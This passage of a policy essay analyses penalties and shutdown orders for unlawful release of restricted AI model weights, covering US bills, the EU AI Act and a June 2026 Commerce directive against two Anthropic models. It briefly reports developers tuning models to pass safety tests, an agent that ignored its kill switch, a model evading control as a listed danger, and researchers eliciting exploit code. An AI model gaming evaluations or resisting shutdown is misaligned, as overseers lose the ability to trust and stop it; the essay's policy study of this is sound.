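Intent should matter most in setting the penalty. A company that publishes the code for profit has considered the rule and decided to break it, so the penalty must be large enough to change that decision. An engineer who accidentally makes a storage folder public has made no such decision. A company that knew its security was poor and did nothing falls between the two. The regulator should treat honest mistakes with some care, because it needs the company's help immediately afterwards. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who misreads a rule and, when an auditor treats him as a cheat, stops trying to comply and concentrates on winning the dispute.

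The model's capability also matters, measured by its lead over lawfully published models on the day of release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system for deciding on open-weight releases, based on demonstrated safety and risk in context. A regulator could use the same tiers to set penalties, so that a company would know how severe the consequences would be before it published anything.

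Concealment should raise the penalty sharply. A company that deletes its access logs, or tells the regulator that a leaked file is fake, delays the response during the hours when hosts might still remove most of the copies. Fast reporting should lower the penalty for the same reason. The reporting deadline should be set in hours and run from when the company knew of the release or ought to have known. Otherwise a company could gain time by not monitoring its systems.

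A reduced penalty for reporting a breach works only if the full penalty is a credible threat. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, mine safety directors and nursing directors often took the inspector aside to point out problems that head office had refused to pay to fix. They did this partly out of fear, because they thought cooperative people were the least likely to be punished. According to the book, they would have had no reason to think so if the agency never punished anyone.

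A company can also earn a discount on its penalty by helping with containment. It can give hosting sites a digital fingerprint of the file, hand over download records and warn the people most exposed to attack. The regulator should credit the effort rather than the result, since no company can recover every copy. The regulator could also make the company pay for the investigation. Ayres and Braithwaite cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which persuaded E. F. Hutton and Gulf Oil to fund independent lawyers who reported publicly on the companies' wrongdoing. An offender has reason to cooperate if doing so ends its punishment sooner.

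Earlier breaches should increase the penalty only if the company hid them or failed to fix them. The regulator should ignore breaches that the company reported promptly and fixed, because companies would report fewer incidents if every report counted against them later.

The discounts need a limit. No amount of help should reduce a deliberate release to a warning, or a company could plan both the release and its apology in advance. The legislature should write the factors and the limit into the statute, since a regulator free to choose any step could abuse that freedom. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted the law to cap the maximum sanctions, specify the offences that could attract them and preserve appeals to independent courts.

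### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose that a licensed company has annual revenue of $10 billion and has spent $500 million training a model, which the regulator has restricted.

- **Case A:** the company publishes the model without permission, expecting to gain $300 million.
- **Case B:** the company keeps the model private, but one of its employees leaks the weights.
- **Case C:** the company's security is weaker than its licence requires, and a thief takes the weights and posts them.

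The public gets the same weights each time, so any difference in punishment has to come from what people did.

| Case | Where it starts | What would move it up | What would move it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Large fine and suspension for the company; criminal investigation of the people who made the decision | Concealment, or an earlier release of the same kind: revocation | Immediate report and real help: a shorter suspension and a smaller fine |
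| B | Criminal charge for the employee; no penalty for the company if its security met the licence conditions | Managers encouraged the leak: treat the company as in Case A | The employee owns up quickly and helps to trace copies: a lighter sentence |
| C | Criminal charge for the thief; fine for the company | The company had ignored warnings or hid the theft: suspension | The company reports within hours and repairs the weakness: a smaller fine |

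The penalty in Case A starts high because the company's breach was calculated. The suspension is also protective, because the managers who published this model may control others that are just as dangerous, and a fine would leave them in charge of them.

In Case B the employee has no licence to lose and could not pay a fine proportionate to the harm, so criminal law is the only serious sanction available. If hundreds of people could copy the weights without needing to, the company's security was weak and the regulator should treat it as in Case C. Ayres and Braithwaite describe regulators who work cooperatively with a company while prosecuting one of its plant managers, and the same approach would often suit a leak. But it gives the company an incentive to hand over a junior employee for prosecution over a leak that senior people wanted, so investigators should find out what the managers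 said and wrote beforehand.

Case C is the one in which the regulator has time to work up the pyramid, because poor security lasts for months. An inspector who finds it can warn the company, fine it and threaten its licence before any theft occurs. A company that had already ignored two warnings should get no further leniency. If nobody expected the theft and the company's failings were minor, a modest fine is enough.

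### The Gladstone action plan

Two American proposals from 2024 combined control over deployment with criminal penalties. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote the first, *Defense in Depth*, for Gladstone AI, a small firm that briefs officials on AI. According to TIME, the State Department commissioned it under a $250,000 contract. VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* reports that the work involved conversations with more than 200 people, including executives at frontier AI companies. The plan was never US government policy. It includes a disclaimer that its views do not reflect those of the State Department or the government, and NTIA, a federal agency, declined to recommend restrictions on open weights that same year.

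TIME reports that the plan urged the authorities to consider "urgently" whether to outlaw publishing the weights of powerful models, with jail as a possible punishment. Frontier companies would also need government permission to train and deploy new models above a certain threshold. A new agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, would have the power to make rules and issue licences.

The executive summary outlines criminal and civil liability but does not match punishments to particular breaches. Congress would decide who is to blame for AI accidents and weaponisation at every level of the supply chain, and would define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. In Case C, covering the whole supply chain could make a cloud company liable if its poor security let the thief in.

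Harris and colleagues propose interim safeguards that the executive branch could adopt by itself, with the agency and the liability rules to follow in four or more years. But a prison sentence requires a statute, so unless Congress acted early on prison sentences, the ban on publishing weights would have to begin without the punishment meant to enforce it.

The plan's stated reason for severe penalties is that the risks are extreme, uncertain and irreversible, so policy needs a wide margin of safety. This supports a high starting penalty for deliberately releasing a dangerous model, but it is a much weaker reason to jail someone for releasing a model that barely crosses a computing threshold.

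The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models* reports that the plan advises regulators not to rely on safety tests, because developers who know the questions can adjust a model to pass. Under a law based on testing, a company could do this to keep its model off a register of restricted models and then publish it lawfully. The statute should make cheating on the test an offence in itself, and punish a release that follows from it as severely as the release of a registered model.

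### The Romney bill

The second proposal, S. 5616, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, sets out its penalties precisely. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it on 19 December 2024 with four co-sponsors. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee and lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations that are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology and cyber operations. Before deploying one, a developer would have to evaluate it and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The under secretary in charge of the office could review the model within 90 days. If it posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the under secretary could prohibit its deployment. "Deploying" a model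 means releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it outside the developer's custody, and expressly includes open-source release.

Section 9 forbids anyone to deploy a model that the under secretary has prohibited, and provides for enforcement in three ways:

- Anyone who knowingly deploys a prohibited model faces up to 10 years in prison.
- The under secretary "shall issue" a fine of up to $1,000,000 per day to anyone who fails to comply with a provision of the Act, or of its regulations, that applies to them.
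- The Attorney General may ask a federal district court for appropriate relief.

The bill creates no licence, so there is nothing to suspend or revoke.

The prison term applies only when someone violates an earlier prohibition, which leaves a large gap. If the company in Case A submits its model, receives a prohibition and publishes anyway, the people responsible risk 10 years in prison. If it publishes without ever telling the office about the model, there is no prohibition to violate. It has broken only the duties to evaluate and notify, so it faces a lighter punishment, the daily fine and whatever a court orders, despite being more secretive. The bill also doesn't expressly require a company to wait for the review to finish, though regulations might have added that requirement.

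A daily fine suits a continuing breach, such as failure to file a report. Publishing the code takes an afternoon, and section 9 does not make clear whether the fine would keep accruing while copies circulate. At the maximum rate, the fine would take 300 days to offset the gain in Case A.

The bill largely does not cover Case B, because under its terms only a "developer" can deploy a model. The definition of a developer includes any person who trains or creates a model, so a prosecutor might try to apply it to an engineer who had worked on the training. The definition would hardly fit an accountant who copied the file. Even for the engineer, the prison term would apply only if the under secretary had already prohibited the model. The thief in Case C is not a developer either, so prosecutors would have to charge him under other laws.

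The word "shall" is a mistake for minor breaches. It requires the under secretary to fine a company that files one report late, although the fine could be tiny. Ayres and Braithwaite criticised the US workplace safety agency for constantly imposing petty fines, which destroyed firms' cooperation without frightening them. The office should be able to give a warning for a breach that the company can still repair.

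S. 5616 deals best with the company in Case C. Section 7 tells the government's cybersecurity agency to develop or identify standards for protecting model weights, and section 8 requires developers to implement them. Ball's draft had no such outside standard. Under S. 5616, the fine could start on the first day a company fell short of the standards, so the office would not have to wait for a theft.

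## Ordering a shutdown and containing the copies

S. 5616 would have left it to a federal court to decide what to order after a model was released. The urgent need then is to stop the copying, which a fine cannot do. A shutdown order's effectiveness depends on who holds the copies.

### What an order can reach

An order works best against people the regulator can identify, since nobody can switch off a copy on a stranger's private drive. A company can halt a training run, switch off its paid service and take down its download page within hours. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can remove a file once it knows which one to look for. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who runs the model on rented chips, although it may see only that the chips are in use.

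The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights gives some idea of what takedown notices can achieve. In early March 2023, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to switch off. Meta sent takedown notices under copyright law. After one notice, GitHub removed llama-dl, a page hosting developer Shawn Presser's script for downloading the files. The script contained no weights, and people could use the torrent without it. By then a programmer had also published llama.cpp, free software that ran the smaller versions of LLaMA on a laptop.

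This was a weak test of containment, because no government had ordered anything and in July Meta published the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. An order backed by penalties would probably have removed copies from more websites, but it is hard to see how it would have stopped the torrent.

The size of a frontier model gives a regulator slightly more time to act. Downloading the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 takes about 35 hours on a good home connection of 100 megabits per second, and three and a half hours on a server with a connection ten times as fast. If the official page comes down on the first afternoon, many home users will have only part of the file, but if it stays up for a week, most of the people who badly wanted the model will have it.

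Most people with a copy would have to rent chips to run it, so cloud companies may be a better place to contain a leak than download sites. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required cloud companies to be able to promptly shut down the machines used by any customer who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Foreign cloud companies could ignore an American order, and compressed versions of a model need fewer chips, so cloud shutdowns would slow misuse but not end it.

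### The directive of June 2026

The closest real case to a shutdown order for a frontier model concerned access to a service. Anthropic had not published the weights of either model involved.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a government licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* quotes the letter's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties". According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*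 (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Asking users for their citizenship at sign-up would not have been enough, because an American customer may have foreign employees and, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, requests also reach a model through other companies' software and automated agents. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew all this and used the nationality rule to take Fable 5 away from everyone. That is plausible, because an official had told Axios that the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

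The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and the vulnerabilities were minor. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7.

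Anthropic was judging its own product, though Dawn reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the directive withdrew a service from hundreds of millions of people while a Chinese competitor still offered the capability in question.

Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June it let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless requests. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's promises to look for security risks, work with the government on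 standards for releases, and report malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. As Spencer Fane notes, the letter sets no criteria for reimposing them and guarantees no notice, hearing or appeal.

### The legal basis and the criticisms

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Commerce relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a particular company to get a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence user. Commerce does this through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without public rulemaking.

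Neither power fits the directive well. Section 744.22 concerns specific countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians and Britons. More basically, a person who sends Fable 5 a prompt receives an answer, not the model. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to such use, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it.

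Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares access to the model with access to a compiled program. Giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program does not count as an export under the regulations, even though a skilled person could work backwards from it to the source code. The comparison seems to weaken a reply Commerce might make, that a rival can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and a court might have settled the matter. But the controls ended a week later, leaving little for a judge to undo.

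The legal position for weights would be almost the reverse. Giving them to a foreigner probably does count as releasing technology, as the Harvard Law Review essay accepts. But the export regulations generally exempt software that is already widely available, which leaves the same gap for public release as entry 4E091 did.

The procedure also drew criticism. In Members of Congress' *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick for his evidence and his criteria for lifting the order, whether Anthropic had been able to fix the problem first, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the directive had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one (S&P Global, 2026). He said that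 the government had made its own assessment, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the office responsible for such work. If researchers from that office tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, as Anthropic says, it is hard to see why the company had only 90 minutes.

The government got a fix in under three weeks. The law firm HSF Kramer thinks cooperating may have served Anthropic better than suing. Mayer Brown accepts that public evidence supported the concern about foreign intelligence services, and suggests that Commerce could later publish technical thresholds that apply to every developer. Publishing them first would have been better, because other companies could not tell whether they would receive the next letter.

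### What should trigger an order

One of the four members, the Republican Jay Obernolte, put his name to a bill the following month. The *FRONTIER Act* (Obernolte, 2026) would license independent auditors, not AI developers, but section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a developer's work on a frontier model, its deployment or its internal use. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

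- death or serious injury to more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to property.

The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or the model evading human control.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026, uses the same figures but has a shorter list of dangers. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* summarises them as biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer's controls.

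Tests like these suit a dispute like the one in June, where a model is in lawful use and people disagree about how dangerous it is. They work poorly for unlawful release, because experts could argue for weeks about whether a billion-dollar disaster is imminent. With a register of restricted models, the regulator would decide which models were dangerous before anyone published them. To get an order, it would need to show only that the model was on the register, that nobody had permission to publish it, and that the file online was the same model. A digital fingerprint can prove the last point for an exact copy. If somebody has altered the file, an expert can compare its weights with the original's.

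Another weakness of the FRONTIER Act is that the Secretary must lift an order if doing so would not bring back an imminent catastrophic risk. Once ten thousand people have the weights, a developer could argue that its own download page makes no difference to that risk and ask to restore the page. A release law should forbid the developer from continuing to distribute the file, no matter how many copies are already in circulation.

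In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. Where "necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although the article calls this a request, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. The Commission does not have to show a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage before using the power. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and if the company offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

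The power has applied only since 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to judge it by. Recall is also an odd remedy for weights. The Act defines it for AI systems, as returning a product to its provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A provider can disable a model on its own servers but not a copy that a stranger has downloaded. A dialogue would also be far too slow while people were still downloading the file.

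### Whether an official or a judge should decide

The two American bills differ most over who can stop a model. Under Obernolte's bill, the Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before completing a technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, but would have to explain why in writing.

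A provisional order would last 45 days at most. The company would have 10 days to apply for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the application. Commerce would carry the burden of proof and would have to show the company the information it had relied on. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

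No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. Commerce could therefore keep a model offline for about six weeks without defending its decision to a judge. The June controls lasted 18 days, so under this bill they could have ended before any ordinary court review.

Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, even after finding an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. No other agency or official could halt one. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk to Commerce. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting a power that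 the government has already used against it. Still, a judge would have asked on the first day for the reasons that Lutnick's letter left out.

| Design | Status | Who decides | What justifies an order | When a judge can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 directive | Used, then withdrawn | Commerce Secretary | Risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | After the order, if somebody sues |
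| EU AI Act, Article 93 | In force | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | After the Commission acts |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a final order, which may take up to 45 days |
| Anthropic's draft | Draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk from a shorter list of dangers | Before the order |

Requiring a judge's approval need not cause much delay. Under ordinary federal court rules, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, initially for up to 14 days. A statute could guarantee that a judge is on call for these cases at night and on weekends.

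For published files, though, the regulator should probably be able to order an immediate takedown without first going to a judge. The order would lapse after three days unless a judge confirmed it. The evidence about a registered file is simple enough to check in that time. If the regulator has made a mistake, the owner can put the file back, but a restricted model left online for three days may have spread too far to contain.

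Stopping a paid service is more disruptive, because customers may have built their own products on it. The developer can also watch for misuse and block users while the case is in court. A judge should approve a shutdown order beforehand unless the service itself is causing immediate harm.

### Who must obey, and how to check

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This would have meant stopping the training, the model, and every altered version that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

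The clause covered only copies within the developer's control. This limit addressed open-model developers' fear that they would be liable for failing to switch off other people's computers. It was fair, because they had no way to do so. But a developer that had published its weights could comply by turning off its own servers while thousands of other copies kept running.

In June, Anthropic was able to turn its models off for everyone but not for foreigners alone. A licence could require a developer to show that it can cut off one customer, one country or one product, and to rehearse doing so. Off switches can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that an OpenAI agent once failed to respond to its kill switch, and someone had to stop it manually.

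An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. That would include a cloud company running the model on the developer's behalf, but probably not a stranger who posted the file or the website where it was posted. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs, but only the same parties would have to obey it. A release law should therefore let the regulator address orders directly to hosting sites and cloud companies, whatever wider duties they have.

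The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, has ordered some companies to delete models. Most of these orders concerned companies that had obtained or used people's data improperly, and required them to delete both the data and the algorithms built with it. In 2021 Everalbum, the company behind a photo storage app, had to delete face-recognition models developed with users' photos and confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Under a settlement announced in 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had to delete algorithms built with customers' images and tell third parties to delete theirs.

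These orders are only a partial precedent. The FTC reasons that a company should not keep what it made from data it misused, but the developer of a restricted model may have trained it lawfully and hold a licence to keep it. Deleting every copy could also destroy evidence and make it harder to study what the public now has. The regulator should instead make the company keep one sealed copy and delete the stray ones, such as those on contractors' servers.

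The sworn statement is worth borrowing, because the executive who signs it has a personal reason to make sure it is true. The regulator should still check the statement, and can do so by sending test requests to a service that is supposed to be off, inspecting access logs, asking cloud companies what the developer's account has been running, and searching the main hosting sites every day for new copies.

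### How an order ends

Lutnick's letter of 12 June applied "until further notice". Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. Commerce would also have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary, and send every emergency order to Congress within three days. The Center for American Progress wants similar disclosure and court review, and suggests that Congress might also have the power to override an order.

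Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit seems aimed at letters like Lutnick's. It might not stop another such letter, because Commerce could say it was acting against foreign espionage, as its choice of legal authority in June already implied.

The parts of an order about a leaked model should end at different times. The part that binds hosting sites and cloud companies can end when the restriction on the model ends, once lawful rivals have caught up. The part that requires a developer to repair its security should last until an inspector has confirmed the repair, even if the leaked model is obsolete, because the same weakness could expose the developer's next model.

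### The order in Cases A, B and C

In Case A, the company has deliberately published its restricted model. Within hours, the regulator should order the company to take down the file, hand over its fingerprint and download records, and stop helping people install the model. Hosting sites and cloud companies should get orders at the same time.

The company's paid service should probably stay on, because it still has safeguards and the company can see how people use it. Closing it would push customers towards the free copies. If the company should not profit from the model, a fine can take away the profit.

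In Case B, the company wants the leaked file gone as much as the regulator does, so the important order is the one against the employee. A court could require him to surrender his devices, delete any online copies he controls and name the people he sent the weights to. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would be little use against him, because he did not act in concert with the developer. If he had used BitTorrent, orders to the large websites would remove the easiest downloads but leave the torrent running, much as happened with LLaMA.

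An order in Case C is far more useful before the theft than after it. Suppose an inspector finds that hundreds of accounts can copy the weights while the model is still in training. The regulator could order the company to halt training and isolate the weights until it has fixed the problem. If the $500 million training run lasts 100 days and the costs continue during the halt, a week's delay costs about $35 million. That would be far too much to impose for a late report, but it is small compared with losing the whole model.

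After the theft, the regulator would have to pursue the copies through hosting sites and cloud companies, since the thief may be anonymous or abroad. It would still need to issue an order covering the company's other models, because the thief may know how to get back in. The regulator should lift that order only after an independent tester has tried and failed to copy the weights.

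## Setting the fines

A takedown order can slow the copying, but it leaves the company with whatever it gained by publishing. A large enough fine can take that gain away and discourage other companies. Most fines in current American statutes and bills are far too low to do this for a large developer.

### The deterrence formula

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of deterrence in 1968. A company that weighs costs against benefits compares what it would gain from an offence with the expected fine, which is the amount of the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. The fine deters the company only if

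fine × probability of punishment > gain

so the fine has to be larger than the gain divided by the probability. In Case A, the company expects to gain $300 million by publishing its restricted model. If it puts its chance of punishment at 90%, the fine must exceed $300 million / 0.9, or about $333 million.

A company that publishes under its own name might still put its chance of paying the full fine at only 90%, because the government has to decide to sue, win the case and refuse a cheap settlement. If the company thought the chance was 50%, the fine would have to exceed $600 million. If it published through an anonymous account and thought the chance was 10%, the fine would have to exceed $3 billion.

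The gain is hard to measure because a company that gives its weights away earns nothing from the download itself. The $300 million might come from selling support, attracting engineers or weakening a rival. A regulator would have to rely largely on the company's own forecasts, and managers who expect an investigation may write little down.

The maximum fine could be set at a multiple of the gain to cope with this uncertainty. A fine of twice the gain deters the company whenever the chance of punishment is above 50%, so the regulator doesn't need an exact estimate. In Case A the maximum would be $600 million. The regulator could cut that by up to 44% to reward a company that reports quickly and helps with containment, and the fine would still be above $333 million.

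To make the offender bear the harm, the formula uses the expected harm instead of the gain. Suppose the release creates a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, and the fine should be about $1.1 billion. If the chance is only one in 10,000, the fine drops to about $11 million, which the company would willingly pay in order to publish.

Some economists would accept that result because the gain exceeds the harm, but that reasoning doesn't suit a restricted model. The law already forbids publishing the model without permission, and nobody can say with confidence whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.01%. The gain is a better starting point for the fine, which should be higher if there is good evidence of greater harm.

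### Ways of fixing the amount

With a fixed cap, companies know in advance the most they can be fined. But a cap that a small developer could survive is trivial for a large one like the company in Case A, which earns $1 million in less than an hour.

As the Romney bill showed, a daily fine suits a missing report better than a release, because it is hard to say when the publication of weights ends. If a court stopped counting when the company took down its page, a company fined $1 million a day would owe $3 million for three days online, even though copies circulated for years. If the court kept counting for as long as copies existed, the fine would grow forever and the company could do nothing to stop it. Neither total would depend much on how much the company gained or how dangerous the model was.

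Counting each download as a separate violation would produce larger fines, such as $1 billion for a thousand downloads at $1 million each. But automated programs may make many of the downloads, and copies shared through BitTorrent never appear in the company's records. A daily fine is more useful for enforcing the duties that follow a release, such as taking down the page and handing over the download logs.

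A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company, but it is crude because revenue may have little connection with the release. At a rate of 3%, a conglomerate with $400 billion in revenue would risk a fine of $12 billion, even if AI were a small part of its business. A start-up that had raised $1 billion from investors but sold only $20 million of services would risk $600,000.

Setting the fine as a share of training cost would penalize that start-up and relate the fine to what the company gave away. But a cheaply trained model can be just as dangerous as an expensive one. The share would also have to be large. In Case A, the company spent $500 million on training, so a fine of $333 million would be two-thirds of that.

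A release law should probably allow a fine of twice the gain, a share of training cost or a fixed minimum, whichever is highest. The share of training cost would be useful when the gain is impossible to prove. Export-control law already has a maximum penalty based on twice the value of the transaction, but a free download may have no transaction value.

### What Case A would pay

The table applies current laws and bills, and one vetoed bill, to Case A. It assumes that the weights stay on the company's page for three days and that the whole $500 million was spent on computing power.

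| Law or bill | Status | Formula | Most that Case A would pay | Does it cover an unlicensed release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Up to $1 million per violation | Nothing if the company follows its own framework and files its reports; otherwise $1 million per breach | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Nothing if it meets the same duties; otherwise $1 million for a first breach | No |
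| EU AI Act, Article 101 | In force | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $300 million | Not as such, but it may cover a release that breaches the Act's safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Up to $1 million per violation per day; up to $10 million a day for breaching an emergency order | $3 million for a missing report; $30 million for defying an order | Only if an emergency order already forbids it |
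| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Bill | At least $1 million a day | At least $3 million; no stated maximum | Only if the developer has not taken part in government evaluation |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Up to 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $50 million; $150 million for a later violation | No licence, but it would have forbidden some dangerous releases |

None of these texts makes publication without a licence an offence in itself. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to copy and modify, so publishing weights counts as deployment. A large developer needs no permission to do this, but it must publish a transparency report at or before the release and follow a safety framework that it writes itself. If that framework allows open release, the developer can publish a dangerous model and owe no fine.

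The penalty clause in the California Business and Professions Code (2025) covers four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a forbidden misleading statement, not reporting an incident, and not following the framework. Section 1427 of the N.Y. General Business Law covers almost exactly the same ones. New York enforces its separate duty to register with a smaller daily fine. Under the N.Y. General Business Law (2026), a state office may charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure, or $365,000 a year.

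Both states started with higher maximum fines. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million. In New York, the earlier text of *New York General Business Law § 1422* (2026) allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced that text. Even a $30 million fine would not have deterred a company expecting to gain $300 million. The first version of the RAISE Act would also have forbidden a large developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was closer to a release offence than anything in the current penalty clause.

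Article 101 comes much closer. Three per cent of $10 billion is $300 million, which equals the gain in Case A. With a 90% chance of punishment, the expected fine is $270 million, so the company would still gain $30 million on average. A rate of 3.4% would be just enough to remove that gain. The AI Act's 7% ceiling for prohibited uses of AI, such as social scoring, would allow a fine of up to $700 million.

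The European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks and protect their models against theft. The Commission might therefore argue that publishing dangerous weights breached the duty to reduce risk, or that the company in Case C breached the duty to protect its model.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would need to have a current disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. This is registration rather than licensing, because the government could not turn down a company that filed properly. The penalty would be $10,000 a day. Obernolte's bill also treats the release of weights as a possible "substantial modification" of a model, which would require a new public report. The company in Case A could avoid the fine by publishing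 that report alongside the weights.

The $10 million daily fine is more serious, because it enforces an order that the Commerce Secretary has already issued. If a company ignored the order, its fines would reach $333 million in 34 days, compared with 334 days at $1 million a day. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September.

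The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that did not take part could not lawfully deploy an advanced system. The bill's penalty is unusual because $1 million a day is the minimum, so a court could in principle impose much more. But a developer that handed over its model and information would have met the condition for deployment, even if the tests went badly. The bill would punish the company in Case A for hiding the model from the programme, not for publishing it. Both federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

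SB 1047 is useful mainly because it tied fines to computing cost. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives SB 1047's maximum penalties as 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, the bill covered a newly trained model only if its computing cost exceeded $100 million at average market prices. The maximum fine for a first violation involving such a model would therefore have been more than $10 million. Using market prices also stops a company from lowering its fine by citing a private discount on chips. The percentages were still too low for Case A, and they applied only to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety.

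The laws also differ over Case C, in which a thief posts the weights. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is a reportable incident only if it results in death or injury. If nobody was hurt, a company that kept quiet for ten days would owe nothing for failing to report. The FRONTIER Act would require the company to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. A company that reported after ten days would be seven days late and could owe $7 million.

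### When the offender cannot pay

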